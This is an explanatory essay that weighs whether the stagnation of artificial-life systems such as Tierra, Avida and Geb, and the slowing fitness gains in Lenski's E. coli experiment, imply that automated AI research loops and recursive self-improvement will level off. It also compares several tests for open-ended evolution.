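# What stagnation in artificial life tells us about automated AI research loops

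## What is being compared, and what is the argument?

The field of artificial life studies lifelike processes by building them, mostly in software. Since about 1990, some of its researchers have filled computer memories with small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete, hoping that evolution inside the machine would keep producing new forms as it has on Earth. They call such evolution open-ended, though they disagree about the exact definition. Their experiments mostly produced a burst of novelty and then little more. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), who had built evolutionary algorithms themselves, wrote in *Open-endedness* that even the most sophisticated ones "run out of steam pretty fast".

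AI companies and university groups now build loops with a similar structure. A language model proposes a change to a program or an AI system, a test accepts or rejects it, and the next proposal starts from what passed. A sufficiently advanced loop would design and train its own successor without human help, which is what AI researchers usually mean by recursive self-improvement. The artificial life record looks like a warning because people have built systems meant to keep improving unaided before, and those systems stopped improving. The strength of the warning depends on how similar the two kinds of loop are.

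### Tierra and Avida

The best-known of the early worlds is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). It is a simulated computer with a block of memory, the "soup", that holds 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single program, the "ancestor", which is 80 instructions long and only copies itself. It searches for the marker patterns at its beginning and end and subtracts their addresses to get its length. It then reserves a free block of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy, which gets its own simulated processor.

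Tierra also introduces errors, because copying alone would only fill the memory with ancestors. It flips a random bit in the memory about once for every 10,000 instructions executed, and it flips bits in new copies about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. One real processor runs all the programs, a short slice of each in turn. Once the memory is about 80 percent full, a routine named the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that make errors as they run move up, so the reaper tends to remove old and faulty programs first.

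Nearly every random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. Ray therefore designed a language that tolerates changes better, with only 32 instructions and jumps that search for a matching pattern nearby instead of using a numbered address. A small error can then change a program greatly and still leave it working. For example, flipping one bit in instruction 42 of the ancestor makes the program measure itself as 45 instructions long. Its offspring then lack the copying routine and can reproduce only by running a neighbour's.

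Programs that copy themselves faster or last longer leave more descendants. This is the only form of selection, since nobody scores the programs. That was the point for Ray, who dismissed simulations with predefined genes and fitness functions as "dead ended, not alive".

Avida put some of the scoring back. Its creator, the physicist Chris Adami, saw Tierra as a proof of concept and wanted an experimental system he could use as biologists use bacteria, according to the 2003 feature *Digital Evolution*. Avida's programs also copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time, but they can gain extra time by performing logic functions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine such functions on 32-bit strings. Each function multiplies a program's running speed by 2^n, where n is the smallest number of "not-and" operations that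 can produce the function. The multiplier is 2 for NOT, 4 for AND, and 32 for EQU, which compares two strings bit by bit and marks where they agree. A program is rewarded only once in its lifetime for each function, and an answer with one wrong bit gets no reward.

Since the rewards multiply, a program that performs all nine functions runs 2^25 (about 33 million) times as fast as an equally long one that performs none. Once a program performs all nine, there are no more functions to reward, and the remaining gains come from copying more efficiently.

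### The same parts in a research loop

Anthropic tests each new Claude model with a small research loop, which it describes in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing any of the original correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it, and repeats. Claude is the proposer, which generates candidates. The stopwatch and the correctness checks are the evaluator, which determines which candidates survive. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts as an evaluator anything that turns a candidate into a signal of quality, from a formal proof checker to a human rater. Many loops also have an archive of past candidates, so that new ones can branch from something other than the latest winner.

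| Part | Tierra | Avida | AI research loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A self-copying program | A self-copying program | A program, an agent's scaffold or a model |
| Proposer | Random bit flips and faulty instructions | Random copying errors | Usually a language model |
| Evaluator | Survival and reproduction only | Survival and reproduction, plus rewards for nine logic functions | Tests, benchmarks, judge models or people |
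| Archive | The programs now in memory | The programs now in the population | Saved candidates, sometimes including low scorers |

The most obvious difference is between the proposers. A bit flip in Tierra is random, whereas a language model can read the code and the last test results before suggesting a change. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) builds a theory of AI evolution on this contrast between random mutation and systems that design their own descendants. The evaluators are more alike than they may look. Avida has a list of tasks that people wrote in advance, and in that respect a research loop with a fixed benchmark resembles Avida much more than Avida resembles Tierra.

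### How much of the work the loop takes over

In the mildest case, a language model improves something else while staying unchanged itself. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, for example, prompt the model with selected earlier algorithms and feedback on them, and ask for a better one. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) already uses the word "stagnation" for runs of these two systems that stop improving. The results help AI research only when they are used in it. Chen and colleagues give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has discovered algorithms used in the infrastructure of AI development.

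Other loops let an agent rewrite its own scaffold, which is the code, tools and prompts around a language model that make it act as an agent. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) starts from one coding agent that edits its own code. Every version that compiles and can still edit a codebase goes into an archive, from which the system picks parents for new versions. In AIDE², which *ReSI* (2026) gives as an example of recursive improvement, each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. The underlying model stays fixed in both systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents also stay fixed, and its designers left changing them to future work. *Hyperagents* (2026) takes up that work with systems that also try to improve the mechanism that produces the improvements.

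The full version of an automated AI research loop trains a successor model. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had not yet reached that point, and that people still supplied the goals.

An agent may rewrite much of its own code without getting any better at rewriting it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished improvement within a fixed algorithm, which runs into diminishing returns, from improvement of the ability to improve, which might not. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) adopt this distinction in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and place virtually all current systems in the first category. People also still audit the outcomes in nearly all of the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed. The argument from artificial life is about closed loops, which run without new ideas, goals or judgements from people, and these remain rare.

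### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Artificial life systems stagnated: after a time they produced nothing more that was new.
2. The causes lie in general features of closed loops, and not in the peculiarities of small programs in small memories.
3. AI research loops have those features.
4. Nothing that AI research loops add, such as a language model as proposer or far more computing power, removes the causes.

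So AI research loops will level off as well.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about general features. Without it, there is only a track record, which is weak evidence because an AI laboratory has little in common with 60,000 instructions of memory. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) make the kind of general claim the argument needs. They hypothesize that any open-ended system, natural or artificial, must meet all four of their conditions. Individuals must meet some nontrivial criterion before they reproduce. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world. Finally, the way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

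A research loop with a fixed benchmark seems to violate the condition about new opportunities, because all the tasks are there at the start and no candidate, however good, adds another. Having people write more tasks would not be enough if Soros and Stanley are right that no human designer could conceive a ladder of tasks rich enough to continue without limit. Writing about AI, Chen and colleagues similarly describe improvement against a fixed, external evaluator as convergent, and reserve "open-ended" for loops that also modify their own criteria or machinery. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) observes that present systems do best where the evaluation protocol and the success criterion already exist.

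The argument can be challenged at several points. The four conditions are hypotheses, and Soros and Stanley's experiment tests one of them in one artificial world. If the older systems stagnated because they lacked computing power, a company with a large data centre may not have the same problem. The language model could also matter, since it starts from a great deal of what people have already worked out, which no mutation in Tierra could draw on. It is hard to say without experiments whether this removes the cause of stagnation or only postpones the effect. People at the laboratories also keep writing new benchmarks. A defender of the argument can answer that a loop which needs people to refresh its goals is not closed, so anyone who raises this objection has conceded the point. That is fair, but the conclusion then covers only closed loops and mostly does not apply to AI research as laboratories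 now practise it.

### What "level off" could mean

People who say that AI progress will level off may mean that it will stop, slow down, or fail to accelerate, and each claim needs different evidence. If progress stops, a measure of capability levels off below some ceiling. If progress slows, there may be no ceiling. For example, the logarithm of time t grows at the rate 1/t, which keeps falling, but the logarithm still eventually passes any given level. If capability rises by the same amount every year, progress does not accelerate, but it could still transform the world in a few decades.

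The mildest of these, a failure to accelerate, is enough for some debates. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines its target as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will undergo accelerated growth leading to a discontinuity in human history. A failure to accelerate defeats that claim even if progress never ends, but it can be hard to spot from the outside. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, for example because a laboratory spends more on computing. The model also shows that a process that does feed on itself can at first look like ordinary growth.

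Even if progress eventually stops, the other conclusions don't necessarily follow. A burst of novelty followed by little more is roughly an S-shaped curve, which accelerates before it flattens. In Burtsev's model, too, self-amplification can be strong for a while and then end as further progress gets harder. So even if all four premises are true, AI capability could still rise sharply before levelling off, conceivably far above human ability, because the premises don't determine the height of the plateau. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the timing and height of the plateau as open questions, and proposes looking for scaling laws that would predict both from the early part of a curve.

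Anthropic sketches three futures. In the first, the trend stalls, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely because it has not yet seen any of the curves it measures bend. In the second, efficiency gains compound while people keep setting directions and judging results. In the third, AI systems build their successors themselves. Only the third depends on a closed loop, so an argument about closed loops applies directly to it. The argument applies at best indirectly to the second, which Anthropic considers more likely.

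### Who actually makes the argument

The closest published argument is Yampolskiy's *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018). He opens with his own April Fools' joke, that Google was laying off programmers because evolving neural networks would now do their work by recursive self-improvement, and asks why it was a joke. Part of his answer is that nobody runs evolutionary algorithms for the long term, because their outputs would "quickly stop improving and stabilize". This comes very close to drawing a conclusion about self-improving software from stagnation. But he identifies computing resources as both the main limit and the main opportunity, so by his account enough hardware might undo that conclusion. The paper also predates loops that use a language model as the proposer.

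Elsewhere, the parts of the argument are spread across two literatures, and the reader has to combine them. Zhang and colleagues draw on the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, which holds that automata below some critical complexity can only build simpler ones, while those above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so. They conjecture that language models are below a similar threshold, and note that most autonomous self-improvement loops quickly plateau. They do not draw on the experimental record of Tierra and its successors. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues from chemistry that seventy years of work on making self-replicating life have produced components but no self-sustaining whole, and that improving AI components under human direction is likewise far from a self-sustaining process. *Large Language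 Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues for limits from the AI side, because a change is an improvement only relative to some criterion, which has to stay meaningful as the system changes.

Writers who do connect Tierra and Avida to present-day AI tend to use them to make a different argument. The essay *The artificial life lesson* takes them as evidence of how hard it is to specify a goal. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, finds both systems encouraging and cites them as proof that evolution works on computers, as part of a case for growing AI in a digital ecology. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) is much more hopeful than the forecast a reader could easily draw from its title and three decades of stagnant artificial worlds. It counts a program that plays Go at a superhuman level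 among the open-ended systems that people have already built.

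## Did the artificial life experiments really stop producing anything new?

The first premise is that artificial life systems eventually stopped producing anything new. This is close to common knowledge in the field, and Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* reports it as such, stating that complexity and novelty in Tierra and its relatives "eventually plateau". It is easy to see a plateau but much harder to show that nothing new would have come after it, and most of the doubt about the record concerns this second point.

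### What evolved in Tierra

In Tierra's early runs, the ancestor and its copies filled the memory after about 400,000 executed instructions, when there were about 375 of them. The first parasites typically appeared within a few million instructions. These were short programs that borrowed a neighbour's copying routine, like the 45-instruction one described earlier. Some hosts of 79 instructions then turned out to resist them. When Ray put a parasite between two of these hosts, it reproduced for a while and died out, whereas parasites and ancestors could coexist indefinitely. The resistant hosts dominated some runs for long periods, during which new parasites appeared but failed to spread. Eventually, a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance.

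Other programs, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control. It replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so from then on the parasite spends its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. In the closely related populations that remained, programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and then cheaters evolved that took advantage of them. Ray had designed none of this, and he called it open-ended evolution.

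The programs also shrank, because each got equal slices of processor time and a shorter program finished copying itself sooner. Ray's *Evolutionary Optimization* (1995) compares runs that differed only in their random numbers. In each run, the programs shrank to some minimum size and stayed there, even when he let the run go on much longer. The lowest minimum was 22 instructions. A program of that size needed 146 processor cycles to copy itself, compared with 839 for the ancestor. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, so they stopped improving before they had exhausted what was possible. Ray concluded that they had reached a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse.

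Ray also made long runs in which processor time was proportional to a program's length, so short programs had no advantage. His *Macro-Evolution* (1995) reports that nearly all the programs stayed between 80 and 90 instructions long at first. This lasted for 178 million instructions in one run and 1.44 billion in another. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. Anyone who had stopped the slowest run after 1.4 billion instructions would have reported that the system had permanently stopped changing. After the increase in length, quiet periods with one or two dominant sizes alternated with chaotic ones, though Ray had not yet seen a community leave the new size range.

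The longest of these runs was 2.86 billion instructions. Ray's larger computers executed about a million Tierra instructions per minute, so the run took only about two days of computing. It takes about 300,000 instructions for 375 ancestors to copy themselves once, so the run lasted only about 9,000 generations.

### Longer programs that were no more complex

A jump from 80 instructions to 400 looks like progress, but a program can get longer by filling up with code that does nothing. The physicist Russell Standish worked out a way to tell the difference. Standish (2003), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured a program's complexity by the amount of information needed to specify what it does. In simplified form the formula is

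C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω

where ℓ is the program's length and ω is the number of programs of that length that behave in the same way. The base is 32 because Tierra's language has 32 instructions. Suppose that 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything at all without affecting its behaviour. Then 32²⁰ programs are equivalent to it, and its complexity is 80 − 20 = 60. Adding an instruction of pure junk raises both terms by one and leaves C where it was.

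The hard part is deciding which programs behave the same way. Standish took the programs from a long size-neutral run and ran them in pairs in a stripped-down simulator. He counted programs with the same results against all opponents as one kind, which left 26 kinds. He could not check every possible variant of each, so he changed instructions one or two at a time, followed the changes that did not affect behaviour, and took random samples where there were too many to follow. Even so, the calculation used nearly eight years of processor time.

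Over six billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526. Their complexity did not grow. None of the 26 kinds scored higher than the ancestor, which Ray had written by hand. A selection from Standish's results shows the pattern:

| Length of program | First appeared (millions of instructions) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (the ancestor) | 0 | 70 |
| 157 | 66 | 63 |
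| 236 | 359 | 64 |
| 182 | 402 | 49 |
| 194 | 2,461 | 43 |
| 397 | 3,321 | 34 |
| 38 | 5,104 | 26 |

The 397-instruction program is five times as long as the ancestor but half as complex, and more than nine tenths of it is junk by this measure.

This is good evidence that complexity did not rise, but it is less clear about novelty. Seventeen of the 26 kinds had appeared by 402 million instructions. Nothing new appeared for the next two billion instructions, and then the other nine kinds did, the last after five billion. These nine were all fairly simple but behaved differently from everything before them. So whether this run stagnated depends on whether "new" has to mean "more complex". Standish warned that the run was not especially long, and that real complexity may take much longer to build up in the junk.

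Standish later looked for conditions more favorable to complexity growth. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, he made processor time proportional to program length raised to some power. At power 0, short programs have the advantage and evolution shortens the ancestor. At power 1, length is no disadvantage, and programs grow until one of them takes up more than half the memory and can no longer reproduce. Standish tried the powers from 0.9 to 1 in steps of 0.01, mostly for ten billion instructions each. The best run, at 0.96, produced a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor within the first 50 million instructions, or half a percent of the run. Another program more complex than the ancestor appeared at 4.1 billion instructions, and only simple ones appeared after that. Standish called this a small pilot study and saw no open-ended growth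 of complexity in it.

Standish also wondered whether he was measuring the right thing. The complexity of individual organisms on Earth stayed largely flat for the first two billion years of life, and since the Cambrian period the clear growth in complexity has been in ecosystems. A digital ecosystem might likewise become richer while its members stay simple, but he knew of no good way to measure that.

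Researchers in the field judge Tierra more harshly than these data alone would justify. *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016), a report on a workshop in York that brought together many of the people who build such systems, says that each run of Tierra eventually reached "a state of stasis" in which the only new variants were selectively neutral, meaning no better or worse at surviving than the old ones. This is stagnation in the full sense, but the report does not extend the verdict to every system. It lists Geb, which a statistical test classed as open-ended, and mentions early results from Avida in which fitness kept rising without an apparent limit.

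### Slowing down with and without a ceiling

In real data, progress that is about to stop and progress that is only slowing down can look the same for a long time. Two simple formulas show why. In both, w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations, so both start at w = 1.

With a ceiling: w = at/(t + b) + 1

Without a ceiling: w = (bt + 1)^a

The positive constants a and b are chosen to fit the data and mean different things in the two formulas. The first curve is a hyperbola, which reaches half its total gain by generation b and then slowly approaches a + 1. The second is a power law, which also flattens but, like the logarithm, has no upper limit. Once t is large, doubling the time multiplies fitness by about 2^a.

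The best data for comparing the two come from real bacteria. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment follows twelve separate populations of *Escherichia coli* under constant conditions. Every day the team moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria grow for six or seven generations until the sugar runs out. The team freezes samples every 500 generations, and because the bacteria revive when thawed, it can make later generations compete against their ancestors.

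Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted both curves to 50,000 generations of such contests in 2013. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the resulting numbers. For the hyperbola, a is 0.7007 and b is 4,431, which puts the ceiling at 1.70. For the power law, a is 0.0950 and b is 0.00515, so each doubling of time adds about 7 percent. Putting different values of t into the two formulas gives the following fitness values:

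| Generations | With a ceiling | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 30,000 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 200,000 | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

From generation 5,000 to generation 40,000, the curves are never more than about 2 percent apart. With noisy measurements it would be hard to choose between them by eye, even though only one of them has nearly finished.

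The power law fitted the 50,000 generations of data much better than the hyperbola. When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski used only the early generations to predict the later ones, the hyperbola's predictions were always too low, while the power law's were accurate. Lenski and colleagues then tested both on new data from more than 1,100 further contests. The hyperbola predicted that fitness would rise by 1.3 percent between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9 percent. Fitness actually rose by 5.1 percent, and it rose in all nine populations they could test.

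The experiment is still running. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* reports that the team has frozen samples from generation 80,000 and is "pretty sure" that fitness is at an all-time high. IFLScience's *The longest running evolution experiment has been going for 80000 generations* dates that generation to 2024. The populations have since moved back to Michigan State University after 7,000 generations in Texas (Barrick, 2025, *Return of the coli*).

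"Fitness" here means the ability to outgrow a competitor in the same flask. *The stagnation paradox* points out that people often misread the result as bacteria simply growing faster and faster. When grown on their own, the evolved populations yield fewer but larger cells than the ancestor. The choice of fitness measure could also create or hide a trend. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, checked this by recalculating fitness in the contests per daily growth cycle instead of per generation. The ranking of the twelve populations changed at almost every time point, but the long-term trend was the same.

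The fitness measurements also leave out the most striking change in the flasks: one population evolved the ability to eat citrate. The medium contains citrate, but the ancestor could not eat it, and the ability took tens of thousands of generations to appear. Taylor and colleagues describe the result as amounting to a new species. Lenski and colleagues had to exclude that population from their fitness measurements because the standard contest no longer works for it, so the smooth, slowing curve comes from populations that did not evolve this ability.

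### Ten Avida populations that looked finished

Wiser, with Lenski, Ofria and two others, later applied the same two curves to Avida. Avida is harder to judge than Tierra because people supply the tasks. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, an earlier paper by Standish, repeats the criticism that Avida needs these tasks to keep evolution from stagnating. But Avida has a great advantage over bacteria because researchers can copy a population and continue the run from that point ten times.

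In *The Boundedness Illusion*, Wiser, Dolson and colleagues (2018) used a version with 77 logic tasks, in which a program can be rewarded up to ten times for the same task. They evolved ten populations from the same ancestor for 200,000 generations. Because rewards multiply, fitness soon became extremely large, so they fitted the curves to its base-2 logarithm, which rises by one each time fitness doubles.

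The curve with a ceiling fitted all ten populations better. On the Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure for comparing models, a difference of more than 10 counts as very strong evidence, and the smallest difference here was 3,150. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a ceiling. Wiser and colleagues recorded fitness every 20 generations, and the calculation treats each record as independent evidence, although in a population that is barely changing each record nearly repeats the last. Still, from this comparison alone, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that the populations were close to their limits.

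Wiser and colleagues instead took the most common program from each population and started ten new runs from it, again for 200,000 generations. If the ceilings had been real, none of these 100 runs should have exceeded them. Seventeen did, from five of the ten populations. In the most extreme case, the predicted ceiling was about 2^48 times the ancestor's fitness, and the best run reached 2^73, about 24 million times the ceiling.

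That population shows how the mistake arises. Its fitness hardly changed from generation 80,000 to generation 200,000. Soon after the restart, the fitness of one of the ten copies rose from just under 2^40 to over 2^60 in a few quick steps. If those steps had come slightly earlier, the data would have included them and the fitted curve would have looked completely different. Other copies rose more slowly and ended up even higher.

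Avida's rewards make such jumps possible. A program that evolves the ability to do a new task can double its fitness at once, and one that performs the task inside a loop can collect all ten rewards and multiply its fitness by up to 2^10, or 1,024. Ordinary improvements are too small to see on a graph that shows these jumps. Four of the copies in the same group look flat, but one of them gained more than 35 percent. The bacteria took 50,000 generations to gain 60 to 70 percent, which isn't considered stagnation.

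The paper also argues, without new runs, that at most one of the ten predicted ceilings can be the true one. The predictions ranged from 2^47 to 2^97, but all ten populations descend from one ancestor through an unbroken chain of programs that could reproduce, so in principle mutations could lead from any population to any other. This is correct, but it shows little about what a population will do in practice, because the route may run through programs so poor that no population would ever take it. Wiser and colleagues themselves make a similar point about upper limits. A finite system must have a best possible program, but if that program is far enough away, it has no effect on what happens in an experiment.

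Of the 100 runs, 83 stayed below their ceilings. Wiser and colleagues reply that a ceiling applies to all future time, so a single run above it refutes it, and that they had only doubled the time. This is a convincing answer to the claim that the populations *cannot* improve further, but the ceilings were still rather good forecasts for the next 200,000 generations. For five of the ten populations, the new runs consistently ended up below even the curve with a ceiling. Only one population had many runs that beat both curves. A population that looked finished usually made only modest further gains, but occasionally it improved sharply.

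It is also unclear how much of this progress was new in the sense that interests artificial life researchers, because all 77 tasks were on the list from the beginning. If every reward doubles fitness, the list offers 770 doublings, though the practical maximum is surely lower because a program that did everything would need a lot of extra code. The best populations had used about 75, so they were far from exhausting the list, unlike a population that has mastered all nine functions in the simpler version of Avida. The experiment shows that evolution can keep making progress on a large set of given problems long after it appears to have stopped, but it does not show evolution inventing problems of its own. Taylor and colleagues similarly distinguish adaptations that are new but belong to a known class of possibilities from adaptations that fall outside any class fixed in advance. They found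 many examples of the first kind in artificial systems and were unsure whether any showed the second.

### How much of the premise is left

The case for outright stagnation rests mainly on Tierra. Programs under pressure to be small reached a minimum size and stayed there, complexity did not rise in the run that Standish analysed, and people who knew the system well eventually saw only neutral variation. I would give this evidence more weight if there were more of it. The complexity results come from one detailed analysis and one pilot study, and Ray's runs were short by the standards of the later experiments. One of them showed no change for at least half its length before it jumped, so some of the others may have ended too early.

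The case for slowing is much better. Both the bacteria and the Avida populations made most of their gains early, and Wiser and his co-authors found no limit that held up in either. If living bacteria in an unchanging flask also improve more and more slowly, then slowing cannot be what separates artificial evolution from biological evolution. The better candidate is the kind of novelty that appears during the slow period. One population of bacteria began to live on a substance that had been in the flask all along and that nobody had set as a task, while the Avida populations completed more of the tasks on a preset list.

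No finite run can show whether a system would have produced something new later, so the answer depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. At the York workshop, some participants wanted to presume that artificial life systems are unbounded and may just need more time and larger worlds, which leaves sceptics to find the obstacle. Others thought the systems lacked something essential. Taylor and colleagues record the disagreement without resolving it.

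The first premise of the argument about AI is therefore too strong. The record supports a weaker premise, that new things became much rarer in runs as long as researchers could manage, and may have stopped in Tierra. If the other premises hold, this makes it reasonable to expect closed loops to slow down, but not to expect them to reach a ceiling. The Avida runs show why a flat stretch in a curve is not enough to infer one.

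## Why do researchers disagree about which systems are open-ended?

Whether a run has stagnated depends on what counts as new, so longer runs alone cannot settle the question. Researchers have proposed several tests, and a system can pass one and fail another. The oldest test still in use measures how long evolution preserves things. A later one measures several kinds of change separately. AI researchers have added definitions based on surprise and on useful information.

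### Counting how long things last

In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) proposed a test that works on both software and fossils. They reasoned that a useful innovation tends to persist, so the ages of an evolving system's components hold information about adaptation.

To use the test, a researcher first chooses the "components", which may be genes, whole genomes, species or larger groups. Each component gets a counter. The counter goes up by one in every time step in which the component exists, and drops to zero if the component dies out. Three statistics follow from the counters:

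- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of all the counters divided by the diversity.
- New activity is the sum of only those counters that have just become high enough to suggest that the component is useful, again divided by the diversity.

Suppose a system only ever contains three components. A is present throughout, B dies out after step 3, and C replaces it. Suppose also that components rarely reach an age of 3 by luck, so a counter at exactly 3 counts as new activity.

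| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Counter of B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter of C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diversity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total activity | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

At step 6, for example, the counters add up to 9 and their mean is 4.5. C has just reached 3, so new activity is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5.

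In a real study, the threshold comes from a "neutral shadow", a second population in which births and deaths happen at the same times as in the real one, but the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Components in the shadow can last only by luck, so their ages show how much persistence luck produces. Bedau and his co-authors built a shadow for Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. They had no shadow for the fossil record, and instead assumed that any family of organisms that left fossils at all was probably well adapted.

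The last step is to look at the long-term trends and assign a class. The original scheme had three classes, and Alastair Channon later added the last two rows:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive evolution | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3a: unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded |
| 3b: unbounded | bounded | positive | unbounded |
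| 3c: unbounded | unbounded | positive | unbounded |

The fossil record came out as unbounded and Echo did not.

As Maley explains in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), a statistic counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far grows at least in proportion to time. A statistic that grew logarithmically would therefore count as bounded, and so would one that followed the power law fitted to Lenski's bacteria, even though both would keep growing without limit. Class 2 therefore includes systems whose statistics grow forever, but more and more slowly.

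### The artificial world that passed

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), Channon applied the test to Geb, an artificial world he created. Up to 400 agents live on a grid of 400 squares, where they can turn, move forward, mate with the agent in front or kill it. Each agent's genome contains rules for growing the neural network that controls it. The network takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. As in Tierra, nobody scores the agents.

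In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Its agents kept each other moving by responding to each other's signals. Then "rebels" evolved, which picked up these signals, turned to face the circling agents and attacked them. Most rebels had complicated networks, many of which Channon could not work out in detail. He could say little about the later species except that they were different.

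He chose as components the growth rules that agents actually use. At first he counted whole rules, but some mutations altered a rule without affecting what it did, and the altered rule counted as a new component with its counter at zero. He therefore left out the parts of the rules where this happened most. Limits on the number of agents and neurons kept diversity bounded, so Geb could pass only if mean activity rose. In a typical run of six million time steps, with over 580 million births, mean activity rose far above the shadow's and new activity stayed positive. Seventeen of the 20 runs showed this pattern, which put Geb in class 3b and made it the first self-contained artificial system to pass.

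Channon responded to this success by looking for faults in the test, and found two. One is that the test uses the mean, which a single surviving component can raise forever. If one of ten components never dies out while the other nine are replaced every three steps, then at step 1,000 the permanent component has a counter of 1,000 and no other is above 3. The mean is over 100 and will keep rising, but the median stays at 3 or below, so Channon required the median to rise as well.

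The other fault is that the shadow population drifts away from the real one. After millions of steps of random selection, the two have so little in common that the shadow no longer shows what luck alone would do to the real population. To correct this, Channon reset the shadow to match the real population after every 1,000 steps and compared the two component by component. A component's score rises by one if only the real population still has it, falls by one if only the shadow does, and otherwise stays the same.

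In the example with A, B and C, suppose the shadow is reset after every step and random selection would have eliminated A in four of the six steps. A then scores 4 instead of 6. C earns a point at step 4 because it is new in the real population, but none at steps 5 and 6 if the shadow keeps it. Its score is then 1 instead of 3, and it probably survived by luck.

Luck should produce negative scores as often as positive ones, so the most negative score in a run shows how high a lucky score might be. No score in Geb fell as low as −30, so Channon set the threshold for a real adaptation at 30. Geb passed the test again, with a rising median. This was the typical result in 20 new runs, although three effectively ended in extinction and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributed such failures to the small population.

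### Can a dull system pass?

Maley investigated this with toy models. In one of them, Urmodel 3, each square of a grid holds a fixed 32-bit string, the "host". Parasites are also 32-bit strings, and a parasite is fitter the more bits it shares with its host. Its offspring spread to neighbouring squares and displace parasites that match the host no better than they do. Maley stopped the runs when half the grid was full. Until then, diversity and mean activity kept rising and new activity was positive, the signature of unbounded evolution. But Maley wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with the model as an example of open-ended evolution, because its niches came from outside and its products would never surprise anyone.

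Channon replied that Urmodel 3 had not passed. It showed less new activity than its own shadow, and Maley had watched only its early growth. Maley expected the model to overtake the shadow if it kept growing, but it had not done so, so Channon is right about the test as written. In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), Channon adds that Stout and Spector deliberately tried to get unlifelike systems into the unbounded class, using random drift, fixed goals and goals that changed at regular intervals, and failed each time. This is good evidence that the revised test is hard for unlifelike systems to pass, though the attempts came from one study.

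In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even to systems that pass fairly. They point out that the counters cannot distinguish a component that selection only preserves from one that is part of continuing change. If just over half of the components never change, the median rises forever, whatever the rest do. A stable ecosystem with a little turnover could therefore fall into the same class as Geb.

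Researchers could try to answer this by looking at what Geb's agents have learned to do, but Channon found it impossible in practice to identify new behaviours as they emerged. In 2024 he wrote that Geb was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the full test, and that a system whose evolved behaviour people could watch would be a major advance. So the best evidence that anyone has built open-ended evolution is a set of rising curves, with no list of what evolved.

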